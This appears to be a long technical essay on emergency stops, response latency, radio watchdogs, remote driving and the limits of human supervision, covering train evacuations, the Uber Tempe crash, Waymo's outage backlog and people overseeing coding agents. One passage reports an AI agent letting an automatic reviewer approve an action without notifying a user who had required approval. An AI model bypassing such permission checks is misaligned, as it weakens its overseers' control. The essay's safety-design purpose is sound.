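The rules required the driver to investigate before opening the doors, because passengers in the tunnel might have stepped into the gap beside the wall and touched a live rail. Passengers shouted over the intercom that there was a fire, but the driver thought they were saying "fight" and went back to look without making an announcement to the whole train. About 100 seconds after the stop, passengers began climbing out between the cars and over safety barriers to the platform. About 13 people, including children, got out this way before the driver opened the platform doors just under four minutes after the stop. RAIB recorded no injuries, and the fire brigade confirmed that the train was not on fire. While the line was suspended, another train was stuck in the tunnel behind this one.

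The alarm and brakes worked as designed, but the halted train was safe for less than two minutes. After that, frightened passengers created a danger that the smoke had not posed. Designers estimating the risk of a halted train, lift or driverless bus therefore have to include what people inside will do if nobody tells them what is happening. Announcements and platform staff help keep people safe during such a stop.

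London Underground had trouble retaining this lesson. Eyles (2015), writing for the rail regulator, listed all six recommendations from the Holland Park investigation as implemented. On May 5, 2023, smoke and a passenger alarm stopped another train as it left Clapham Common, with two cars in the tunnel and four still at the platform. RAIB's *Uncontrolled evacuation of a partially platformed train at Clapham Common* (2024) estimates that around 100 of the 500 passengers got out through windows and the doors between cars. Staff began opening the side doors after about four and a half minutes. London Underground had used Holland Park as a training example for years but later dropped it from the syllabus.

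### Approved exit states

Few physical tasks can be stopped cleanly at every moment. *Physical AI Safety* (Gill-Lakhowal, 2026) proposes that automation teams approve exit states in advance, so that a robot responds correctly when someone withdraws its authorization to act. This may happen even when there is no fault or immediate hazard.

For example, if the warehouse robot is driving with its lift down, the approved exit may be to brake and cut the power. If it is carrying a raised pallet, it may first lower the load. If the pallet is halfway onto a rack, lowering it could tip it into the aisle, so the robot should apply the lift brake and wait for a person. If the robot is touching someone, the designer may forbid any further movement, since lowering the lift could crush a foot.

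Many plants already have parts of such a plan. Gill-Lakhowal cites PackML and ISA-88, standards that divide packaging and batch processes into defined states, and the positions that valves take when they lose power. Teams should check whether these cover every phase of the task, and record how quickly a withdrawal reaches the motors and who approved each exit.

Gill-Lakhowal recommends testing the plan by withdrawing authorization at random points and comparing the robot's behavior with the approved exit. Random timing can miss short phases. If the pallet is halfway onto the rack for 2 percent of the task, 100 independent random tests have a 13 percent chance of never stopping the robot there. A team should also deliberately test each phase and the transitions between phases. The Holland Park train stopped during such a transition, with only part of the train at the platform.

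### Choosing between stopping, continuing and degrading

A designer can choose between stopping at once, continuing, and degrading by comparing their expected harm. Degrading means abandoning the task but keeping enough power and control to reach a safer state. To calculate the expected harm of each response, the designer multiplies the probability of each outcome by its severity and adds the results. The designer then approves the response with the lowest total.

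Suppose a humanoid robot is walking toward a worker, so a colleague presses the stop. The numbers below compare a robot with a working balance controller to one with a faulty controller. They are illustrative, on a scale where 10 points is a minor injury and 50 is a serious one.

| Response | Controller works | Controller faulty | Expected harm, 5% chance of fault | Expected harm, 30% chance of fault |
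|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continue | 20% × 10 = 2.0 | 80% × 50 = 40 | 3.9 | 13.4 |
| Cut power | 15% × 40 = 6.0 | 15% × 40 = 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Controlled descent | 5% × 10 = 0.5 | 60% × 50 = 30 | 2.0 | 9.4 |

With a 5 percent chance of a fault, the controlled descent is best. With a 30 percent chance, cutting the power is better even though the robot falls. The two are equal at about 19 percent. The designer needs to compare that threshold with the probability of a fault given that someone has pressed the button. People often press emergency stops because the robot is behaving strangely, so a fault is much more likely then than in ordinary test runs, where the controller might fail only once in a thousand.

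The same calculation shows how confident a car should be that nobody is trapped under it before it pulls over after a collision. Suppose staying in the lane has an expected harm of 0.5 points, while pulling over has an expected harm of 0.1 points if nobody is under the car and 80 if somebody is. Pulling over is then better only if the chance that someone is trapped is below about one in 200. A car that has just hit something and is unsure where the impact occurred can hardly be that confident.

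A serious objection to letting a machine choose how to stop is that this gives it back discretion over the human's command. When a colleague tells a robot to stop, it may calculate that it should keep walking. If its estimates are wrong, or training has distorted them, the command fails when people need it.

The objection is strong against a robot that runs this calculation itself after someone presses the button, but weaker if people make the comparison at the design stage and the robot only looks up the approved exit for its current phase. The London Underground alarm works roughly this way. Pulling the handle between stations does not stop the train, but the designers chose that response, and it depends on a simple fact about the train's position. Some discretion remains whenever a learned system has to identify the phase. The Cruise car might have followed a good exit plan for a side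 impact and still dragged the woman.

Designers can limit the robot's remaining discretion by removing "continue" from the list of exits, using simple sensors to identify the phase, and setting a deadline for each exit. An independent circuit would cut the power if the robot missed the deadline. On a humanoid, this could still cause a fall, but only after the safer exit had failed. A second button would let the colleague cut the power immediately, since she may be able to see that the worker has moved clear. But she would then have to weigh the effects of two stops in an emergency, which ISO's rules for the red button are meant to avoid.

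## How long an intervention takes

Even a well-chosen exit state protects the worker in the aisle only if the robot enters that state before reaching her. Response latency is the time from when a hazard appears to when the hazardous action ends, and it has up to five parts. Engineers can put a firm upper limit on some parts, but for the others they can only estimate the usual delay and how often it is much longer.

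| Part | In the warehouse | Can an engineer set an upper limit? |
|---|---|---|
| Sensing | A scanner registers the worker | Yes for a safety scanner, no for a learned recognizer |
| Human reaction | The colleague notices, decides and moves her hand | No |
| Transmission | The command travels to the robot | Yes by wire; by radio, only with a watchdog |
| Processing | A controller acts on the command | Yes on a safety controller, often not on an ordinary computer |
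| Physical stopping | The brakes bring the robot to rest | Yes, for a stated speed, load and floor |

A safety scanner sweeps the floor at a fixed rate, so its maker can state the longest time it needs to register an object. A neural network may also process camera images at a fixed rate, but nobody can say how many images it will need to recognize a person who looks unfamiliar. *Runtime Safety Engineering for AI-Driven Autonomous Mobile Robots* (Negri, 2026), a hazard analysis from Amazon Robotics, describes hypothetical scenarios to design against. In one, a robot misjudges workers in yellow vests because its training data did not prepare it for them. In another, fifteen people and eight other robots crowd the scene, and the total latency reaches 116 milliseconds, above the target of 100, although every component stays within its specification.

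A protective stop does not depend on human reaction time, which is the most variable part of an intervention's duration. An overseer may react within a second on one occasion and look away for ten seconds on the next, so the average reaction time is a poor guide to the worst case.

### Turning time into distance

Designers of machine guards convert latency into a distance. ISO 13855 gives the formula, and ISO published its current edition in November 2024, replacing the one from 2010. As set out in Pilz's *Safety standard EN ISO 13855 for the positioning of safeguards*, a guide from a maker of safety equipment, the minimum distance S between the safeguard and the hazard is:

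S = (K × T) + D_DS + Z

K is a person's approach speed, 1.6 meters per second for walking and 2.0 for a reaching hand. T is the overall response time, which combines the response time of the safety devices, the machine's stopping time and a tolerance. D_DS allows for how far someone can reach past the safeguard, and Z allows for factors such as measurement uncertainty and weakening brakes. If engineers measure T instead of calculating it, they use the highest of ten measurements.

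Suppose a robot arm takes 0.5 seconds to stop after a person crosses a light curtain, a row of light beams that triggers a protective stop when interrupted. A person moving at 1.6 meters per second covers 0.8 meters in that time, so the curtain must stand at least 0.8 meters from the arm's reach, plus the two supplements. If stopping the arm instead depended on a colleague who needed 1.5 seconds to react, T would be 2.0 seconds and the distance would be 3.2 meters before the supplements.

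The 2024 edition also covers machines that move toward the person, adding a term for the distance the machine travels before it stops. If the warehouse robot is driving at a steady 1.6 meters per second, takes 0.1 seconds to respond and then brakes at 4 meters per second squared, it travels 0.48 meters and stops in 0.5 seconds. The scanner must detect a worker walking toward the robot at a distance of at least 1.28 meters, again before any supplements are added.

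For road vehicles, speed matters more because braking distance grows with its square. A car traveling at 13.4 meters per second (30 miles per hour), with a total delay of 2.0 seconds and braking at 6 meters per second squared, needs:

13.4 × 2.0 + 13.4² / (2 × 6) = 26.8 + 15.0 ≈ 42 meters

The car covers nearly two-thirds of its stopping distance before the brakes begin to work. An automatic system with a delay of 0.2 seconds would stop the same car in under 18 meters.

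### Stopping a machine by radio

Unlike a wired button, a handheld radio stop relies on a message that can get lost. During early tests for *Field Notes on Deploying Research Robots in Public Spaces* (2024), a robot drove out of range just before the stop command could reach it, and its motor controller kept carrying out the last command it had received.

The usual remedy is a heartbeat, a short message that the handset sends at regular intervals for as long as the robot is allowed to move. A watchdog on the robot restarts its countdown whenever a heartbeat arrives and triggers a stop if the countdown runs out. Losing the link therefore stops the robot, much as a snapped wire does in a button circuit. The length of the countdown also sets an upper limit on transmission time.

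A heartbeat alone does not cover every failure. In one of Negri's scenarios, interference wipes out the stop message without tripping the watchdog, so the robot does not detect the command. Negri's remedy is to make the robot acknowledge a stop command within 10 milliseconds. If no acknowledgement arrives, the sender repeats the command up to three times. Another solution is to include the state of the button in every heartbeat, so that losing one message delays the stop only until the next one arrives.

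A network can also buffer messages and deliver them late, so a backlog of heartbeats from before the button press could keep a robot moving. Each message therefore carries a sequence number, and the robot rejects any that arrive out of order. A checksum, a number computed from the message's contents, lets the robot detect messages that interference has corrupted.

PROFIsafe, an industrial safety protocol, combines sequence numbers, checksums and a watchdog. Ding, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots*, used it at Siemens to stop a Unitree G1 humanoid over a wireless link. If the link fails, the robot halts and keeps its balance instead of cutting its power. The program that receives the stop command runs on the robot's ordinary computer, which has no safety rating. Ding and colleagues can therefore use established methods to assess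 the stop function only until the command leaves the external safety controller, and they claim no safety level for the robot's own response.

### Setting the watchdog

A watchdog has to wait longer than the slowest ordinary message takes to arrive, or it will stop the robot when nothing is wrong. A link's longest delays therefore matter more than its average delay. In *Converging Safety and Security*, Beuster, Doebbert and Scholl (2026) sent safety messages over three kinds of link in an office with other Wi-Fi networks nearby, recording 10,000 cycles for each configuration.

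| Link | Average delay | Longest delay |
|---|---|---|
| Ethernet cable | 4 ms | 8–10 ms |
| Wi-Fi 6 | 5–6 ms | 73–90 ms |
| Private 5G | 27–31 ms | 52–61 ms |

Wi-Fi was about five times faster than 5G on average but needed a longer watchdog timeout. The safety protocol added much of the 5G delay because it requires a request and a reply. Without the protocol, the average 5G delay was 15 milliseconds. Encryption and signatures added at most about 4 milliseconds. At twenty messages a second, 10,000 cycles would take just over eight minutes, so the longest delays in the table come from a short sample and are not upper limits.

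*Measurements of the Safety Function Response Time* (2024), an earlier paper by the same group, reports tests in which a light barrier or a wireless emergency stop triggered a stop over private 5G. The system carried out more than 99 percent of the triggers in under 99 milliseconds, and the slowest took 113.5 milliseconds.

Designers choose very different timeouts. For handheld panels that control factory machines, *Reliable Low Latency Wireless Communication Enabling Industrial Mobile Control and Safety Applications* (2018) gives a heartbeat every 4 to 8 milliseconds and a watchdog timeout typically below 30 milliseconds. The rescue robot in *Athena* (2026) cuts its power after 300 milliseconds without a message. A robot moving at 2 meters per second would travel 6 centimeters in 30 milliseconds and 60 centimeters in 300 milliseconds.

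A longer timeout makes false stops rarer. Suppose a handset sends twenty heartbeats a second, and each has an independent 1 percent chance of getting lost. The chance that any given three in a row are all lost is 0.01³, or one in a million, so a robot that stops after three missed heartbeats would stop falsely about once every fourteen hours.

| Missed messages before a stop | Time allowed | One false stop about every |
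|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 s | 5 seconds |
| 2 | 0.10 s | 8 minutes |
| 3 | 0.15 s | 14 hours |
| 4 | 0.20 s | 2 months |
| 5 | 0.25 s | 16 years |

A robot that stops after five missed messages instead of three stops 0.1 seconds later, during which a walking person covers 16 centimeters. For a single robot, the reduction in false stops seems well worth this delay. It matters even more in a warehouse with a hundred robots, where the three-message setting would cause a false stop about every eight minutes.

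Real radio losses are seldom independent of one another. A robot that drives behind a steel rack may lose every message until it comes out. Cauchi, Solida and colleagues (2026), in *Feasibility Assessment of Remote Driving via Latency Analysis*, saw the same pattern on the streets of Modena, Italy, where they sent video from a car over short-range roadside radio and 5G at once. Most packets (96.7 percent) arrived first over the roadside radio, but its reception dropped whenever the car left the range of the roadside units.

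Suppose 1 percent of messages are still lost overall, but each loss has a 50 percent chance of being followed by another. A burst of losses then begins about once in 200 messages, and one burst in sixteen lasts for at least five messages. The five-message watchdog would trip falsely about every 160 seconds instead of every 16 years. Waiting for a sixth missed message would only halve the false stops, whereas it makes them a hundred times rarer when losses are independent. Bursts also make acknowledgements less reliable, because three repeats sent within 50 milliseconds can all be lost in the same burst.

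Engineers therefore need to record how long the gaps last where the robot will work, including behind the racks and at the edge of coverage. If long gaps are common, a second radio path helps more than a longer timeout, unless the same obstacle blocks both paths. Cauchi and colleagues, for example, used 5G to fill the gaps between roadside units.

The right setting also depends on whether a false stop only wastes working time or causes a fall, as it does on a humanoid that cuts its power.

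### Delays in remote driving

A remote driver sees the road after a delay, and the car then takes time to respond to the steering. In *End-to-End Latency Measurement Methodology for Connected and Autonomous Vehicle Teleoperation*, Provost, Hawlader and colleagues (2026) measured both delays on a test car in Luxembourg. They timed the steering command with gyroscopes on the driver's and the car's steering wheels, and the video with a light sensor on the driver's screen. The median combined delay was 516 milliseconds over 4G and 498 over 5G.

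The mobile network contributed only about 25 of the roughly 500 milliseconds, while the camera took about 120 and the car's steering system about 270. Provost and colleagues could not measure the camera and steering delays directly, so they estimated both by subtracting the other parts from the total. The car was parked in a lot with good reception. The network could contribute more on a moving car, especially at the edge of coverage.

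In an earlier experiment with a remotely driven Kia, Testouri, Elghazaly and colleagues (2025, *5G-Enabled Teleoperated Driving*) measured a similar video delay, averaging 202 milliseconds with peaks above 300. The measurements were accurate to about 50 milliseconds. A command and its reply took 47 milliseconds on average, but the car sometimes took up to 750 milliseconds to carry out a steering command. They judged the system safe below 20 kilometers per hour but did not test how well people avoided hazards at that speed.

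There is little evidence for a safe limit on delay. Provost and colleagues cite a finding that performance starts to suffer at 100 milliseconds and becomes unacceptable at 500, but it comes from a 2002 study of multiplayer computer games. They also cite a review of remotely operated robots that recommends a maximum of 170 milliseconds. By either standard, a half-second delay is too long for a person to steer around a sudden obstacle.

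If half a second of the 2.0 seconds in the car example were technical delay, the remote driver would have 1.5 seconds to react. Driving more slowly shortens the stopping distance. Tesla's remote staff can drive a car at up to 10 miles per hour, the company told Senator Edward J. Markey's office for its *Remote Back Seat Operators* inquiry. At that speed, with the same 2.0 seconds and the same braking, a car stops in about 11 meters instead of 42.

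Remote staff at most robotaxi companies respond to requests from the software, such as whether it may proceed through a confusing junction, but don't drive the cars. The companies that supplied figures to the senator's office reported average one-way delays of 80 to 300 milliseconds, with worst cases of 333 at Zoox and 500 at May Mobility. The United States has no federal limit on these delays. For a stationary car waiting for a response, they matter much less than the time until somebody is free to look at the request.

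### When every car asks at once

On December 20, 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and darkened many traffic lights. Waymo's driverless taxis treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm before crossing. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. The outage also caused a spike in confirmation requests, and the backlog left some cars waiting on already congested streets.

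In a filing to California's utilities regulator, Waymo (2026) reports that its fleet had no notable trouble for the first few hours. At about 5 p.m., requests rose well above normal and answers began to take longer. Waymo suspended service at about 5:55 p.m. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its vehicles spent time in the affected area and logged 1,593 stops of at least two minutes in which the car could not proceed without help. In more than 96 percent of these stops, the car eventually drove on by itself.

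The figure of 1,593 counts stops, not vehicles, although SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, describes it as more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis. Waymo adds that some of the stops had other causes, such as ordinary traffic. SFCTA reports that at least three cars hindered emergency services. They delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocked firefighters at two fires, including the one at the substation. At a city hearing in March 2026, Waymo declined to say how long its disabled cars had obstructed traffic.

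The main delay comes from waiting for a free remote worker, not from the connection. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) gives a median one-way latency of 150 milliseconds to its US centers and 250 milliseconds to those abroad. In February 2026, about 70 remote workers were on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or one for every 43. That ratio works if requests for help come at different times, but a power cut makes hundreds of cars send them at once.

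A queue can form quickly, as an example with invented request rates illustrates. If each of the 70 workers settles two requests a minute, together they can handle 140. At 130 requests a minute, cars typically wait only seconds. At 170, an increase of less than a third, the backlog grows by 30 every minute. After ten minutes, 300 cars are waiting, and the newest faces a delay of more than two minutes. The cars may also hold each other up. Stanford CIS, a law center, pointed to images of robotaxis blocking other robotaxis, which could mean that staff have to free them in a particular order.

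San Francisco dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for emergency services 31 times and in one case waited 53 minutes on hold, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*. If that phone line is the only way to get a stalled car moved, an official who can see the car and knows where it should go may still have to wait almost an hour.

Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that the disruption looked like an "operational management failure", not a software failure in the cars. The timing supports this view, since Waymo took almost an hour to suspend the service after requests surged. The company has since added an internal alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals. *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026) reports that Waymo can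 also tell the whole fleet about an outage, so cars no longer need to ask at each dark signal. This shortens the queue by removing a human check, which is reasonable if the cars cross dark junctions safely without it. The change won't help in an emergency that produces a different kind of question.

Queues can form between machines too. In one of Negri's scenarios, a warehouse runs fifty robots on a system designed for twenty, and latency rises from 22 to 180 milliseconds without any component failing. A robot moving at 2 meters per second would travel an extra 32 centimeters before responding. A stop that passes a test on one robot therefore needs testing again with the full fleet running, and a remote help desk needs a drill in which most of the fleet calls at once.

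### Hazards too fast for a person

A hazard needs an automatic protective stop if it can cause harm before a person can react and the machine can stop. If a person standing at the button takes 1.5 seconds to react and the machine takes 0.5 seconds to stop, the intervention takes 2 seconds. A remote operator with half a second of video and command delay needs about 2.5 seconds. Both totals assume that the person is already watching, and drivers who have to take over from automation often need longer.

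If a worker steps into the aisle one meter in front of a robot moving at 1.6 meters per second, it hits her in about 0.6 seconds, before any colleague can press a button. If a pedestrian steps out 20 meters ahead of a car traveling at 13.4 meters per second, the car arrives in 1.5 seconds, before the 2.0-second delay in the earlier example has passed. The automatic system with a delay of 0.2 seconds would stop the car with about 2 meters to spare. People are also usually too slow to intervene when someone comes into contact with a robot arm, a hand is near a blade or a humanoid loses its balance.

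Remotely driven vehicles still need automatic braking. *How direct control enables safer teleoperation of autonomous vehicles* (Rosenzweig, 2021) describes a system in which the vehicle brakes for an obstacle whatever the remote driver is doing and keeps the brakes on while the obstacle remains close. Rosenzweig runs a company that sells this technology. As with voice stops, the automatic system should be able to add a stop but not cancel one.

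Slowing a robot down early can give people time to respond to some hazards. Negri proposes limiting warehouse robots to 1 meter per second within 2 meters of a person and to 0.5 meters per second within 1 meter. At the lower speed, a robot 1 meter from a stationary worker takes 2 seconds to reach her. A colleague at the stop button would have no time to spare, so the scanner is still necessary.

People remain useful against slower hazards, especially those that no sensor recognizes. A colleague can stop a robot that is ten meters from a kneeling worker, because the robot needs about six seconds to get there. She can also stop a robot that keeps stacking pallets badly or is heading for a wet floor. A remote worker can help a car waiting at an unlit traffic light if the queue for help is short.

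## Whether the person notices and acts

A slow hazard gives a person time to step in, but this helps only if she is ready to act. Companies and regulators often count a human supervisor as a safety device. This assumes that she is watching, understands what is happening, judges correctly whether to act, feels entitled to act, and has kept the skill to do it well. The evidence is best for the first two assumptions and thinnest for the last.

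### Is she watching?

On the evening of March 18, 2018, an Uber test car driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. An Uber employee sat in the driver's seat to take over if the automation failed. The US National Transportation Safety Board's report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), reconstructs the last seconds before the crash from the car's data and a camera facing the employee.

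| Seconds before impact | Car | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Drives at about 44 mph | Looks down toward her phone |
| 5.6 | Detects the woman but classifies her as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 to 1.5 | Switches between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other", discarding her earlier positions at each switch | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Recognizes an emergency, holds back braking for one second and gives no alert | Looking down |
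| 1 | Still holding back | Looks up |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans to slow gradually | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Hands over control | Starts to steer |

The operator was streaming a television show and had spent 34 percent of the driving time looking down. If she had been paying attention, she would have had two to four seconds to begin responding, and the NTSB concludes that she could probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe.

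Watching the show broke company rules, but the investigators call this kind of distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, the tendency to monitor a system less carefully when it rarely fails. Uber's cars had driven that route about 50,000 times. According to research cited in the report, people are worse at detecting failures in systems that rarely fail, so a supervisor becomes less dependable as the automation improves.

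Uber's design depended heavily on the operator's attention. The software held back braking because Uber feared that false alarms would make the car brake hard unnecessarily and expected the operator to handle real emergencies. By the time the alert sounded, the car was less than four meters from the pedestrian. Uber had also disabled Volvo's emergency braking to avoid possible radar interference, and about five months earlier it had cut the crew from two people to one. Supervisors rarely reviewed the videos that would have shown an operator using a phone.

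After the crash, Uber brought back the second operator and Volvo's braking, and added a camera system that chimes when the driver looks away for several seconds. It also stopped suppressing the self-driving system's braking. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the revised software began braking on its own more than four seconds before the point of impact.

People who supervise coding agents can look away too, and they do so more as they gain experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) gives figures for Claude Code. People with fewer than 50 sessions behind them let the agent run with full automatic approval about 20 percent of the time. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40 percent. Yet experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for people with around ten sessions. (A turn is one stretch of work by the agent.)

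Anthropic takes the rise in interruptions as a sign of active monitoring, which it may be, but experienced users probably also set harder tasks that give them more reason to interrupt. Anthropic's own model classified the reasons for interrupting, which were mostly practical. People most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections (32 percent) or because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much (17 percent). Steering an agent in these ways is different from noticing a dangerous command.

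*SWE-chat*, an independent study by Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026), collected almost 18,000 sessions that open-source developers had agreed to share. About 69 percent of the data came from Claude Code. Users interrupted the agent while it was acting in 4.5 percent of turns. In another 45.7 percent, about ten times as many, they objected after it had acted, with a correction, a rejection or a report that something had failed. Objecting afterward is fine if nobody has used the code yet, but it is too late if the agent has deleted a database.

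Some users also expect the agent to ask them first when it won't. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) tested five commercial agents in May and June 2026. It reports that Claude, with "Needs approval" selected, sometimes let an automatic reviewer approve an action without notifying the user. In one case, Claude created an email draft this way. A draft is harmless, but someone who expects a prompt before every action has little reason to keep watching.

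### Does she understand what is happening?

Experiments with self-driving cars measure how quickly a distracted person can resume driving. Typically, a volunteer in a driving simulator does something else, such as watching a video, until the car signals her to take over. The takeover time runs from that signal until she first steers or brakes deliberately.

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) gathered 520 average takeover times from 129 studies, nearly all of them in simulators. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026), a review of 100 articles, reports that these averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with a mean of 2.72 seconds.

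That range partly reflects how much time the drivers were given. The slowest average comes from an experiment with a 60-second countdown. In an earlier review that Zhang and colleagues summarize, drivers took over in an average of 1.14 seconds with a three-second warning and 3.04 seconds with a seven-second warning. Drivers were also slower to take over when they had been holding a device or looking at a screen, and faster when the request came as a sound or vibration. Older drivers were not consistently slower.

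People can react quickly to a warning and still respond poorly. *A Study on the Entire Take-Over Process-Based Emergency Obstacle Avoidance Behavior* cites an experiment in which drivers reacted equally fast with three, four or five seconds of warning. But the car's accelerations were significantly larger with three or four seconds than with five, a sign of harsher braking or steering.

Regaining control also takes longer than the initial response. In the 540 takeovers reported in *Examining the Effects of Visibility and Time Headway on the Takeover Risk*, drivers took an average of 3.12 seconds to press the takeover button and another 3.89 seconds to regain control of the car. In the longest case, regaining control took 21.2 seconds after the button press.

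UN Regulation 157 is the international rule for cars that keep their lane while the driver does something else. If the driver does not respond to a request to take over, the car must wait at least ten seconds after the request before it begins to stop on its own, except after a severe failure. Ten seconds is longer than the combined average of about seven seconds in the 540 takeovers, and is within the 5 to 15 seconds that the studies in Liang and colleagues' review recommend.

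If the times in the second phase follow a lognormal distribution, a lopsided curve that often fits human response times, about one driver in nine would need more than ten seconds in total. But if the warning comes much earlier, drivers may dismiss it as a false alarm.

At 130 kilometers per hour, the highest speed the regulation allows, a car covers about 360 meters in ten seconds. It can easily give the driver ten seconds' notice of a motorway exit, but not of a tire lying in the lane, so the regulation requires the car to handle sudden hazards itself. The ten seconds also work like a watchdog on the driver. If she doesn't respond, for example because she has fallen asleep, the car stops, whereas the car in Tempe kept going.

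A person can pay close attention to an AI agent and still misunderstand what it is about to do. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) describes a user who asks an agent to deploy a project by running a particular tool. The command on the screen is exactly what the user requested, but the tool also overwrites the project's source code. In another case, a routine database command deletes three tables. The paper proposes running each command in an isolated copy first and reporting its effects. The median report is 0.9 kilobytes, compared with 62.5 for the raw record. A person could read a report that short, but the published timings are for an automated approver.

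### Does she judge correctly?

Automation bias is the tendency to accept what a machine proposes even when there are good reasons to refuse. In Anthropic's test with planted dangerous commands, 13.6 percent of 1,053 testers refused, which suggests the bias can be strong, though fatigue and haste probably contributed to the low refusal rate. Anthropic also compared the testers' decisions with those of its automated check.

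| | Check blocked the command | Check allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

The check alone stopped 937 commands, or 89.0 percent. Adding the testers' refusals would have brought the total to 943, or 89.6 percent. If the testers and the check erred independently, the testers should have refused about 16 of the 116 commands that the check missed, but they refused six. The two seem to miss many of the same commands, so a human reviewer may add less to an automated check than the reviewer's success rate suggests.

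People can also trust a machine too little. Herrmann warns that constant suspicion creates extra work and makes the whole arrangement perform worse. In one of his examples, maintenance software predicts that a pump will fail, and the plant operator keeps a spare ready but lets the pump run to learn how far she can rely on such warnings. This is a sensible way to adjust her trust when a failure would only mean losing a pump, but nobody can test a warning this way when a robot may be about to hit someone.

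### Does she feel entitled to act?

The riders who passed the man trapped in the escalator at Davis station in February 2026 needed no training to see that something was wrong and no permission to press the stop button. Braddish reports in *Escalator accident* that surveillance footage shows more than a dozen people walking past. Perez adds that many were on the adjacent stairs and that the first call for help came after about twenty minutes.

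The footage does not show why nobody pressed the button. Some riders may have thought the man was drunk or asleep, and others may have assumed that only staff could stop an escalator. Indifference to strangers is a less convincing explanation, because in a study of street-camera recordings cited by Perez, at least one bystander stepped in during nine out of ten public conflicts. Elevator World reports that when a rider did press the button after the second accident in July, the transit authority praised the action and announced that any member of the public may do the same.

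Hesitation is not always foolish, since stopping an escalator suddenly can injure other riders. Suppose a stop would prevent the harm, and let p be the chance that the hazard is real, H the harm if nobody acts, and C the cost of a needless stop. Pressing the button is then the better choice when:

p > C / (C + H)

If a needless stop costs a warehouse $500 and an injury costs $1 million, a worker should press the emergency stop when the chance of injury exceeds about one in 2,000. But if she expects a reprimand for a false alarm, and minds an injury to a coworker only twenty times as much as the reprimand, she will wait until the chance is about one in 21. These figures are invented, but they show how an employer's attitude to false alarms can raise the threshold about a hundredfold even if the written rules stay the same.

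### Has she kept the skill?

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automation leaves people with the rare, difficult cases while taking away the daily practice that would prepare them. Zhang and colleagues found that drivers who had already faced one takeover in an experiment responded faster to the next, which supports the part of her argument about recent practice. The takeover experiments don't show how much skill people lose over years of supervising.

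Software developers are certainly getting less practice. Among the developers Baumann and colleagues followed, the share of sessions in which the agent wrote more than 99 percent of the final code rose from under 20 percent to over 50 percent within eight months. Users kept 65 percent of the agent's code in those sessions, compared with 56 percent when they shared the writing with it. Either better code or less careful reading would explain the difference.

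### Who takes the blame

If people fail to notice or act this often, a supervisor may do more to protect the company than the public. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a moral crumple zone, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In her account, the operator protects the technology and its makers by taking the blame, even if the operator had little control over what happened.

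Ben Green examined 41 policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) and concluded that people mostly cannot do the oversight these policies require. He argues that requiring it anyway makes flawed systems look acceptable and lets agencies adopt them.

The Tempe crash largely fits both arguments. Uber could justify holding back automatic braking because an operator was there to brake. The NTSB named the operator's inattention as the probable cause and listed Uber's failures, the pedestrian's crossing and Arizona's weak oversight as contributing factors. Prosecutors decided in 2019 not to charge Uber, while the operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

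The operator chose to stream a show, and she would probably have had time to react if she had been watching the road. Blaming her is therefore partly fair, but it does little to protect other pedestrians. Uber had caught 18 other operators breaking its phone policy in the eleven months to February 2018, so it had good reason to expect that an operator would be looking down when the automation failed.

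The critique is strongest against companies that count a supervisor as a safeguard without measuring whether she is effective. Green would go further and require an agency to show that its oversight works before deploying the system. That seems a reasonable requirement for a company whose machine can kill within seconds.

### Making a supervisor more dependable

Drills are the most direct way to counter lost skill, and the practice effect in takeover experiments suggests that they help. After the crash, Uber began recertifying its operators every year and gave existing operators at least 30 hours of extra training. A warehouse drill should include walking to the button and pressing it, because someone who has done this once knows that they are allowed to.

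Test alarms address complacency by showing people apparent trouble more often. Airports do this by inserting fictitious weapons into X-ray images of luggage. A company could plant harmless imitations of dangerous commands among an agent's requests, much as Anthropic did in its study, and tell users afterwards whether they caught them. The tests also measure how often people catch the problem, though a site needs roughly 140 tests to estimate a rate near 90 percent to within about five percentage points. The tests have to resemble real trouble, or staff will learn to spot only the tests.

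Limiting the number of systems per supervisor makes it more likely that she is free when one needs her. Suppose each robot needs her attention for 30 seconds every 20 minutes on average, at random times. Each robot occupies her 2.5 percent of the time, so the chance that she is already busy when one needs her is 10 percent with four robots and 50 percent with twenty. The limit should be based on how often the systems need help, and it should be lowered when conditions get worse.

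People use stops more readily when stopping is easy and causes little disruption. Interrupting a coding agent takes one keystroke and the work can resume at once, which probably helps explain why users do it in 5 to 9 percent of turns. Herrmann's timed pause would give the colleague in the warehouse a similar option.

Finally, employers can protect people who stop a machine in good faith and turn out to be wrong. After the Tempe crash, Uber's self-driving group began to let any employee report a safety concern and ask for testing to be suspended. Such a promise is only credible if managers keep it after an expensive false alarm and don't later use records of stops to rank their staff. In the warehouse example, removing the reprimand would bring the colleague's threshold back down toward one in 2,000. She would then cause more false alarms, and the warehouse should be willing to pay the $500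 that each one costs.

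## How to stop an AI agent that acts through software

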